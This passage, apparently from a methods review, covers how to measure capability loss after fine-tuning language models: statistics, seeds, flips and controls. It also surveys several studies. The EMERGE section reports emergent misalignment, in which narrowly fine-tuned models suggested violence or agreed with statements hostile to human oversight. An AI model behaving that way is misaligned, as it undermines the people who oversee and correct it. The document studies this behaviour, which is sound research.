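variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

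The covariance is large when both models tend to miss the same questions. In the example, the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.67. A fine-tuned model and its starting model share nearly all their weights, so pairing usually makes the standard error of the difference much smaller.

Few papers publish the number of losses and gains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error is close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), which requires only the accuracy p and the number of questions n. For the example, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points and z = 2.2, which leads to the right conclusion. The approximation is less accurate for multiple-choice scores near the level of guessing.

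These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but some benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without this adjustment. The remedy is to treat each group as a unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases of the same question. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles both pairing and groups.

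When another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further error, which adding more questions doesn't reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications of this kind.

### Averaging out sampled answers

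Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty that two models share, but not the noise from randomly sampling their answers. Wang measured question noise and sampling noise separately and found that sampling noise is typically larger in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated answers can make the test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, with a score near 50%, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points.

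In one of Wang's examples, which resembles a fine-tuning study, two training runs began from the same checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. A paired comparison of single checkpoints gave z = 1.7. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get the same benefit. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, always taking its more likely answer raises every chance above one half to 1 and lowers the rest to 0. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, which repeated testing cannot reduce.

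### From one checkpoint to the recipe

Two runs of the same recipe can differ significantly in a paired test. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, while on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant difference between two checkpoints may therefore come from the seed rather than the data.

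Return to the invented example and suppose that new seeds would change the model's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The uncertainty about the recipe's average effect, after m runs, is

standard error = √(question error² + seed standard deviation² / m).

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | z for a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Same questions, this checkpoint only | 1.1 | 2.6 |
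| Same questions, recipe judged from one run | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Same questions, recipe judged from five runs | 1.3 | 2.3 |

One run establishes that the checkpoint declined, but not that the recipe tends to lower the score. Five runs that also average a 3-point drop would establish that. More runs can't bring the standard error below 1.1 points without adding questions to the test.

The calculation treats the 1.5 points as the spread that a test with unlimited questions would show. A spread measured on the same 1,000 questions already includes some question-level noise, so adding the two terms counts that noise twice and slightly overstates the uncertainty.

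The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with their 25 versions of BERT, combines both sources without this formula. With five fine-tuned models and one starting model, the researcher draws five fine-tuned models at random, allowing repeats, draws 1,000 questions the same way, and recalculates the average drop. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of drops whose spread measures the uncertainty. The starting model stays fixed because everyone who uses the recipe starts from the same file. The method understates the seed's contribution when there are few runs, by about 11% for five runs and 18% for three.

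*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) also resamples both seeds and test items, in order to estimate how much of the variation comes from each.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

When both sides of a comparison are recipes, both vary with the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs per recipe:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the σ of 4.4 points measured in the Greek models, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per recipe and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40, both more than the study's budget allowed.

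If one side is a fixed starting model, the factor of 2 disappears and the same differences need 6 and 20 runs. These are minimum figures because the formula leaves out question noise. They also depend heavily on σ. A 6.3-point difference needs anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per recipe across the 95% interval for the Greek figure, 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Researchers with many past runs can pool them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had six models trained only on reasoning examples, which averaged 73.6, and nine also trained on ordinary conversations, which averaged 66.7. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 models into groups of six and nine, and only about four give a gap as large as the real one (p = 0.0008). This permutation test assumes that the models are otherwise interchangeable, but they came from different versions of the dataset. Allowing swaps only within a version leaves 16 arrangements.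 The real one has the second-largest gap (p = 0.125), which is weaker evidence than the first test gave.

### Testing many benchmarks

Studies of side effects usually test models on several benchmarks, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If training changed nothing, tests on nine independent benchmarks at the 5% level would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one significant result. A paper that reports only its worst benchmark will therefore often report noise.

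The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With nine benchmarks, z must then exceed 2.77. The invented checkpoint, at 2.6, would pass only if the researchers had named its benchmark in advance, rather than picking it as the worst of nine. Benchmarks are rarely independent, because a change in how a model formats its answers can lower several scores together. This dependence changes the 37%, but the correction remains valid.

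Small losses on many benchmarks can also together provide clear evidence. Wang suggests adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number. Nine drops with z = 1 would each look like noise, but together they give 9/√9 = 3. This calculation requires independent results, and even then, if all nine come from one checkpoint, it can't show that the recipe caused the drops. Averaging raw accuracies is less efficient because it gives a short, noisy test such as HumanEval as much weight as MMLU.

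### Losses and gains that cancel

An average score can stay the same even when many answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes flips and reports them in models compressed to use less memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. In 145 of 1,707 public comparisons, accuracy was identical before and after compression, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right from the original.

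Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied the same idea to further training. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, so learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore report both the share of questions that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right. The first minus the second is the ordinary drop in accuracy.

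On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. The expected share of chance losses is the share of lucky guesses before training multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it:

chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

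For the invented example with four options, this is 0.25/3 × 0.28, or 2.3%. The formula for chance gains gives the same figure, so the correction reduces the losses from 8% to 5.7% and the gains from 5% to 2.7%, leaving the 3-point drop unchanged. (Harmon and colleagues' own illustration contains a slip. For a fall from 80% to 70% with 10% raw losses, they give a corrected figure of about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

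They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, asking the models to reason before choosing an option. The table shows some of the models that followed instructions before the extra training.

| Trained model | Training | Corrected losses (%) | Corrected gains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7B | Small set of worked reasoning | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1, 32B | Small set of worked reasoning | 3.9 | 6.2 |
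| LIMO, 32B | Small set of worked reasoning | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| INTELLECT-2, 32B | Large-scale RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | Large set of programming solutions | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The small s1.1 model's average score rose by about 1.4 points, although nearly 8% of its answers got worse. On questions about sport and films, 12.1% of answers got worse and 5.7% improved, while in logic 7.2% got worse and 13.8% improved.

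Not all of those losses are forgotten facts. A count of losses can't be negative, so noise raises it instead of averaging out. If a model answers a tenth of the questions by tossing a coin, two tests of the same model will show, on average, 2.5% losses and 2.5% gains. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model that partly knows an answer may get it right on only some attempts. Their correction accounts for uniform guessing but not for this variation. It can also remove too many losses, because a fine-tuned model may repeat its starting model's guesses.

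The number of answers INTELLECT-2 lost gives a rough idea of the remaining noise, since Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed the model. The 32B version of s1.1 lost three times as many, which suggests a real effect, although the two were trained from different starting models. Answer format can also affect the score, as the Nemotron coding models often put their answers inside program code, where the grader could miss them.

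A direct check is to test the starting model twice and count the flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression, does this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders.

### Showing that a model has not changed

Failing to find a significant drop is not evidence that a model kept its abilities, because a short test may miss a large loss. Singh recommends an equivalence test. The researcher first declares a margin, such as 2 points, and concludes that the scores are equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

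n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × share of answers that changed / margin².

If 13% of answers changed, as in the invented example, testing a margin of 2 points takes about 2,800 questions, and testing a margin of 1 point takes about 11,000. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives only a 60% chance of passing. MMLU is large enough for either margin. With a 200-question subset, such as those Domingues and colleagues used for GSM8K and IFEval, the smallest margin that can be tested for a single model is 7.5 points. A test of that size can show "no significant loss" even when the model has lost several points. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin declared in advance.

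### Control runs that isolate the effect of the data

A significance test can show that a drop is real, but not what caused it. Retraining with new seeds shows whether the drop recurs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise doing this before comparing datasets, since one extra run undermined five of their conclusions. But a drop that recurs with every seed might still come from the learning rate, the prompt format, or fine-tuning of any kind.

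Researchers can separate the effect of the responses' content from these other causes by training a second model on the same prompts with harmless or ordinary responses, as Domingues and colleagues did. Suppose training on bad medical advice lowers a mathematics score by 3 points and training on good advice lowers it by 2. Then only 1 point is attributable to the advice being bad. Both scores vary with the seed. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a single pair of runs could not detect a 1-point effect. Using the same seed for both runs may reduce this noise, but only if their random variations stay similar throughout training.

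A matched control can also differ from the main run in more than the content of its training data. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to write good advice than bad, so training on bad advice may do more damage simply because it moves the weights further. Measuring both models' KL divergence from their starting model would help to check this.

For reinforcement learning, the equivalent control gives rewards at random, so they carry no information about which answers are good. In the Greek study, training with real rewards cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards barely changed it, so the improvement came from the information in the rewards. The control is less informative about side effects. Weight updates from random rewards largely cancel out, while those from real rewards accumulate in a consistent direction. A drop that appears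 only with real rewards could therefore come from the task or from the larger overall change in the weights.

These controls don't correct faults in grading. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's GSM8K responses, the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if it changes how the model presents its answers.

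## Scores on unrelated benchmarks before and after narrow fine-tuning

The broadest direct evidence on side effects comes from EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues published in 2026. They fine-tuned each of eight models separately on thirteen narrow datasets and tested general capability before and after. Two models lost 6.7 and 5.9 points on average, while the other six stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores. Smaller studies also show flat scores with occasional large losses.

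### Eight models and thirteen datasets

EMERGE measures emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, suggested violence as a way to make quick money when given prompts unrelated to programming. A model that has merely become less capable may also give bad advice, so Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately.

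Each of their thirteen datasets contains at least 4,000 deliberately bad responses, such as incorrect legal advice or wrong solutions to math problems. Training lasted one epoch and used LoRA at rank 32 with a learning rate of 0.00001. The capability score is the average of three tests: 500 questions from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. The average excludes a test when the training data covers the same subject.

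| Starting model | Average change in capability (points) |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 |

The 104 fine-tuned models lost an average of 1.4 points. Without Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, the average would be a gain of 0.3 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than Ministral-3-14B and lost nothing.

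The two large losses, of 6.7 and 5.9 points, are bigger than the error from the choice of questions. If a paired comparison has about the same standard error as a single score, the three-test average for one fine-tuned model has a standard error of at most 1.8 points. Averaging over thirteen datasets reduces this less than it would if the comparisons were independent, because they all use the same questions and the same results from the starting model. If the starting model happened to do badly on GSM8K, for example, all thirteen changes would look too favourable. Even without any reduction, the two large losses are more than three standard errors, and the other six changes are all smaller than one.

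With only one seed, the results for individual datasets are less certain than these averages. If a new seed moved the score with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek-language study, the average of thirteen independent runs would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. The runs may not be fully independent, though. They all used seed 0, so the matrices that LoRA added to a given model probably started with the same random values. Each combination of model and dataset also has only one run, so a four-point loss could disappear with another seed. Repeating the Ministral and Gemma-3-4B runs with several seeds would show which datasets harm them.

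### Results by test

The next table shows the results by dataset, averaged over the eight models. Parentheses mark scores that Domingues and colleagues left out of the capability average because the training data covered the same subject.

| Training data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect car advice | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Incorrect career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
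| Incorrect education advice | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Incorrect financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Incorrect science answers | (−1.9) | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Bad medical answers | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Wrong mathematics | −0.3 | (−22.6) | +0.7 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Political opinions | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Malicious answers | (−4.1) | −6.1 | +0.4 |
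| Invented facts | (−0.2) | (+1.5) | +0.8 |
| Flattering answers | (−0.3) | +1.9 | +1.8 |

Instruction following, as measured by IFEval, barely changed, with twelve of the thirteen average changes within two points of zero. Arithmetic scores on GSM8K changed more often, falling by 2.6 to 6.1 points for eight of the eleven datasets counted and rising by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the other three. Noise in the baseline score could shift all of these changes together, but it could not produce the eight-point gap between the largest drop and the largest gain.

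Some of the GSM8K changes may come from answer length. The test stops each answer after 320 tokens, so a model that writes longer solutions after fine-tuning can hit the limit before it reaches the result. Fine-tuning that shortens the solutions would have the opposite effect.

The mean ARC-Challenge score across eight models barely changed for six of the nine relevant datasets, but fell by 10.6 points after training on incorrect legal advice. Answer length and format can't explain that loss, because the test compares the probabilities of fixed options. Every model could have lost about ten points, or two could have lost more than forty and the others nothing. The large losses in Ministral and Gemma-3-4B make an uneven split more likely.

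### Changes in behaviour without changes in capability

The control models, which Domingues and colleagues trained on harmless responses, gained 0.1 points of capability on average. Models that trained on the bad responses lost 1.4, so the content of the responses accounts for a difference of 1.5 points. If seed noise were as large as in the Greek study and all 104 pairs were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 0.6. It is therefore probably real, although the average doesn't show how evenly it is spread over the models. (The main text says that the two models in each pair shared a seed, while the appendix lists the seed as a difference between them. With so many pairs this matters little.)

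In the controls, fine-tuning on thousands of good responses about a narrow subject did not reduce capability on average. The bad responses may have done more damage by moving the weights further, or by making wrong answers more likely without removing the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Training on the dataset of wrong mathematics, the clearest case of training a model to make mistakes, lowered the GSM8K score by 22.6 points and left the ARC-Challenge score almost unchanged.

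Behaviour often changed far more than capability. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B almost never agreed with statements hostile to human oversight. Afterwards, averaged over the thirteen datasets, it agreed in 35% of its coherent responses, but its capability score fell by only 1.7 points. Across all the fine-tuned models, those that lost more capability tended to invent somewhat more facts (a correlation of −0.27), while the correlations with flattery, deception and discrimination were even weaker. Lost ability therefore doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment, and a misalignment score can't be used to measure forgetting.

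A flat capability score can be misleading if the training had little effect on the model or if the tests missed a decline. Qwen3.8-27B's score changed by 0.2 points, but its behaviour didn't change either, so the training may have had little effect on it. Domingues and colleagues suggest the model's design is responsible, since LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 1.0 points, while the share of its open-ended responses that the graders considered coherent fell by 26.5 points. The three capability tests could miss this decline because none of them grades coherence. Even IFEval, which asks for open-ended writing, uses a program that checks only whether the response follows the instructions.

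### A larger run on legal material

Thede and colleagues looked for such losses with CapTrack, a collection of 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, default behaviour and instruction following. They report that SFT on legal material left the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next model's knowledge intact. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests.

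These changes are relative to the starting score, so a 16.4% loss is 13.1 points for a model that started at 80% and 8.2 points for one that started at 50%. The 0.4% gain on MMLU-Pro is less than half a point at any starting score. Relative changes let the researchers combine accuracy with measures such as response length, but they make losses look larger than points would.

The training set was also much larger than in EMERGE, with 60,000 examples, only half of them legal. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model three times and averaged the results, which reduces the noise from sampled answers but not the variation between training seeds.

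CapTrack uses about 19,300 test items, or nearly 700 per benchmark. For a single benchmark of that size, the 95% margin of error is roughly 4% of the score at 80% accuracy and 7% at 50% accuracy. The multilingual loss is much larger than this margin, while the changes in MMLU-Pro and IFEval are much smaller. CapTrack labels a fall of 1% to 5% as minor forgetting, but on a single benchmark a fall of that size may be only noise.

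The losses varied by model family. After SFT on legal material, the average score for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, and stayed stable in the Qwen models. Lower scores in mathematics and programming accounted for most of the decline. Scores on multilingual tests fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models but only slightly in the Gemma models.

Changes in style were larger still. Response length fell by 39.3% in Gemma and 35.8% in Llama, compared with 3.4% in Qwen. Gemma's rate of attempting tasks that lacked necessary information fell by 54.9%. Some users would prefer shorter answers or more caution about incomplete requests, so these changes may not count as forgetting. Shorter answers could also lower mathematics scores if the model leaves out steps it needs. The Llama models wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps after SFT, which fits this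 explanation but doesn't prove it.

Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data. Scores fell less on some tests and more on others, so the legal subject matter was not the main cause. Further training on 60,000 responses in a new style may be enough to produce most of the drift, even if the responses cover a broad range of subjects.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the direction

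The choice of benchmark can change whether a model appears to have improved or deteriorated. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They trained with LoRA for up to five epochs, using four combinations of settings, and averaged results over those settings rather than over repeated seeds.

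After training on 7,473 GSM8K problems, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful responses than before on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but more on 500 requests from another collection, BeaverTails. The same model, Llama Guard, graded the responses to both sets.

Noise may have contributed to this reversal. The starting model responded harmfully to 5.1% of all 1,840 test requests, and at that rate one standard error is about one percentage point for a set of 440 or 500. But the sets also contain different kinds of requests, and a model can become safer on some and less safe on others. Changes in capability also differ between tests, as the gap between MMLU-Pro and the multilingual tests in CapTrack shows.

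Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a case where a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. They trained Qwen-4B on 2,201 ARC questions whose answers were single letters. Its accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, but it also began to answer unsafe requests with single letters. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as harmful, and the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. After the same kind of training, Qwen-8B's rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

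The increases are far too large to be sampling noise, but they don't measure what the grader was meant to measure, because a letter on its own gives no dangerous information. The models had become worse at writing open-ended replies, at least to requests of this kind. A multiple-choice test would not reveal this because it requires the kind of answer the training encouraged.

### Fine-tuning that left MMLU unchanged

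Flat results are informative when the test is large enough to detect a meaningful loss. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports several such results for decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. Li and Wagle updated all the weights of their larger starting model, Qwen3.5-4B. They used one seed per dataset and an MMLU test of 1,200 questions.

Some of the fine-tuning data was for intent classification, or working out what a customer wants, such as to cancel an order. Other mixtures added logic and reading questions. Scores in the table are accuracies in per cent.

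| Training data | Examples | Weight updates | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Intent set, short run | 3,000 | 100 | 75.9 | 44.3 |
| Intent set, full run | 95,461 | 2,984 | 73.1 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning and intent | 9,000 | 282 | 76.9 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning and intent | 21,000 | 657 | 76.7 | 48.0 |
| Reasoning and intent | 30,000 | 938 | 77.9 | 46.1 |
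| Reasoning, intent and long documents | 12,000 | 375 | 77.3 | 45.9 |

MMLU scores were flat for all four mixtures that included reasoning data. The standard error was about 1.2 points, so these tests could have missed a loss of one or two points, but a loss of four is very unlikely. However, MMLU is fairly close to the reasoning data, which also consists of questions with fixed options, some of them similar to MMLU's.

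Li and Wagle describe knowledge benchmarks as virtually flat regardless of the amount of training, but the full run on the intent set lowered MMLU by 4.0 points, or more than three standard errors. MMLU-Pro fell by 3.9 points, about two standard errors on its 800 questions. This checkpoint got worse, but with one seed it is unclear how much another full run would lose.

In a separate test on 231 questions from JevBench, a benchmark for decision models, the full intent run gained 8 correct answers and lost 23 (sign test, p = 0.01). Part of the loss came from a new bias toward "yes". On 74 yes-or-no questions, the number of "yes" answers rose from 36 to 49, although "yes" was correct for only 35. The correct answer was "no" for ten of the eleven new errors on these questions. The intent set contains no yes-or-no questions, so it had no examples that would correct this bias.

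All these runs also had protection against side effects. Li and Wagle added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the starting model and the model in training. When they removed it, benchmark scores stayed flat, but the models became less reliable at stopping when they should, which MMLU scores alone would not have shown. The larger model carried on writing after its answer on 69 of the 231 JevBench questions, compared with none when the penalty was at full strength. The smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, sometimes failed to end its replies in ordinary conversation.

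### An object detector that loses its old categories

Small amounts of data can do much greater damage outside language models, as shown by a study of object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on narrow datasets, a typical one having 247 labelled images and 22 categories. They then tested the detectors on everyday categories that the original versions could recognise but the new data left out.

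Across five seeds, the average precision of the object detector OWLv2 on the omitted categories fell from 55.6 to 7.2. Average precision scores a detector out of 100 for both finding and naming objects. OWLv2 lost less of its ability to find objects. The share of objects that at least one proposed box overlapped by 50% or more fell from 98% before training to 78% afterwards. Overlap is the area shared by the proposed box and the object's box, divided by the total area they cover. When the required overlap was 70%, the share fell from 90% to 38%.

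Variation between seeds was small by comparison. Five runs of one recipe differed by only 2.25 points in the share of objects found, and the run with the best accuracy on the new task did worst on the omitted categories. Two recipes that reached identical accuracy on the new task differed by 11.4 points. Accuracy on the new task was therefore a poor predictor of what the detector had lost.

Bui and colleagues also found that, in three detector designs, fine-tuning reduced coverage of categories the original detectors had learned and increased coverage of categories they had never learned. Mixing a quarter of the original model back into the fine-tuned one recovered some of the lost coverage and lowered the score on the new task by at most 2.5 points.

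The numbers can't be used to predict what a language model would lose, because a detector has different data and a different training objective. But the result shows why test coverage matters. The test for the new task included none of the omitted categories, so it could not have revealed the loss, however many images it contained.

### Apparent gains on distant tasks

Training can also raise scores on tasks that its data didn't cover. Li and Wagle trained their 4-billion-parameter decision model only on text, but its accuracy on MMBench, a test of questions about images, rose from 82.4% to 85.3% after the 30,000-example run. The model correctly answered 57 questions it had previously gotten wrong, and got 19 wrong that it had previously answered correctly (p < 0.001).

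MMBench repeats each question several times with the options in a different order, and the model must get every version right. In 52 of the 57 gains, the starting model had already answered correctly for some orders. Training on shuffled options probably made its choices more consistent. The improvement was real, but there is little sign that the model became better at understanding images.

Two 2025 studies of RL for mathematics report much larger gains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave almost the same results.

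Most of the gain came from better formatting. A control run that rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format reached 65.0% on MATH500 and 28.7% on average. Format training can therefore account for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500. The other 8.6 points are about four standard errors for a 500-question test, so training on the single problem improved more than the model's formatting.

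The starting score was also low. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the same starting model with settings that suited it, and it scored 51.7% on MATH500 without any training, 15.7 points above the baseline in the one-example study. A large improvement from training on a single problem is less surprising if the starting model could already solve many of the test questions but often failed to get credit for them.

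In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and rewards for format alone by 13.8.

Sampling noise can't explain a gain of 21.4 points on 500 questions. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the model's existing habit of writing its reasoning as computer code, which tended to produce better answers. The share of responses written this way rose from 65% to over 90%. The researchers argue that a rule in GRPO that limits the size of each update favours responses the model is already likely to give, even when rewards are random. Training could therefore strengthen a useful habit even if the rewards don't depend on which answers are correct.

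The effect did not appear in most other model families. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards, and some got worse. In the Greek study, random rewards changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Researchers who use random rewards as a control therefore need to repeat that control for each starting model. A gain on a distant task is also weak evidence that a model has learned something new, because better formatting, a different style of reasoning or a low starting score may be enough to produce it.

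### Which scores move

The results of these studies differ partly because they used different kinds of tests, but no kind of test has scores that always stay stable after fine-tuning. The percentages in the table are relative changes from CapTrack.

| Type of test | Little or no change | Clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, fixed options | ARC-Challenge for six of nine datasets in EMERGE; MMLU for four reasoning mixtures | −10.6 points on ARC-Challenge after incorrect legal advice; −4.0 on MMLU after long intent training |
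| Written mathematics | Three EMERGE datasets, with gains below 2 points | Losses of 2.6 to 6.1 points on GSM8K for eight EMERGE datasets; gains above 20 points on MATH500 after RL |
| Instruction following | IFEval for twelve of thirteen EMERGE datasets | −13.5% in Llama models |
| Other languages | Gemma models | −16.4% in the 80B Qwen model; up to −29.4% in Llama models |
| Open-ended replies | Coherence in the two newest EMERGE models | 26.5 points fewer coherent replies in Qwen3-8B; about a third shorter in Llama and Gemma models |

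Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests are the most likely to stay flat, partly because these tests don't depend on how a model writes. They are also the easiest to run, which may be why many papers use them to show that a model has kept its abilities. Scores on written mathematics change more often, and can go up or down. The largest changes tend to appear in languages and reply styles missing from the training data, which standard benchmarks rarely test.

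The starting model matters at least as much as the type of test. After fine-tuning on the same thirteen datasets with the same settings, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same data will affect another.

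## Whether the lost ability is erased or only harder to reach

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that the model lost an ability, or still has it but fails to use it on the test. To tell which, researchers try to undo the drop with something that could not have taught the ability, such as a new prompt or a little training on unrelated text. If the score recovers, the ability survived. A failed repair is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because a different repair might have worked.

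The easiest check is to count only the answers that the grader could read. In the Greek study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% in mathematics, compared with 92.9% for its starting model, but it left out the requested final line in 18.2% of its answers. Among answers that had the line, the two models scored 95.8% and 96.0%. In commonsense, the same filter narrowed the gap only from 6.6 points to 4.0. The filter may also overstate the fine-tuned model's ability, if the model tends to omit the line on questions it would have got wrong.

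### Training on another model's answers

In 2026, researchers investigated why training on ordinary conversation can lower a model's mathematics scores. They used LoRA to train "student" models on a different "teacher" model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests. They tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU, MATH500 and Olympiads, a set of harder competition problems.

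Most students kept their IFEval and MMLU scores. On MATH500 and Olympiads, some did much worse and others hardly changed, depending on the pairing of student and teacher. The losses were larger on the harder MATH500 problems. MMLU needs only a single-token answer, so the damage seems to affect long reasoning in particular. Joshi and colleagues also saw larger drops on generative benchmarks. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

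The researchers first asked whether the students got worse because they were imitating weak teachers. A weak teacher may add to the damage, but the damage can occur without one. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than the Qwen models. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger losses, but the fitted line predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher had equal ability. Much of this relationship came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics, and without them the correlation was 0.389.

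The perplexity of the teacher's text, another possible explanation for the harm, was only weakly related to the losses. Perplexity is high when a model, here the student, gives low probability to the tokens in a text. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had generated. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm. The comparison is imperfect because, if the digits are close to random, the model has little to learn from them and successive weight updates may largely cancel out.

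Training might also act like random noise in the weights, which would hurt the model whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained the student on an even mix of its own answers, labeled "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's answers, labeled "mode B". It did worse in mode B but kept its ability in mode A. Both modes use the same weights, so the weights still held the ability. This is weaker evidence about training on the teacher's answers alone, because the student's own answers may have protected the model, much as on-policy data can.

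### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favour a fourth explanation. A model learns to solve problems with its own steps, checks and layouts, and the teacher's answers push it into a style of reasoning that it uses badly. Qwen models, for example, normally set out mathematics in formatted notation, but stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama-8B.

The best evidence that the lost ability is only harder to reach comes from retraining. The researchers briefly trained the damaged students on chat answers that the same models had written before the damaging run. Most of the lost performance usually came back quickly, although general chat could not have taught a model to solve olympiad problems. Starting a response with some of the original Qwen model's text also helped the damaged Qwen student. It helped Qwen much faster than it helped Llama models, so the text was not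 simply supplying the solution.

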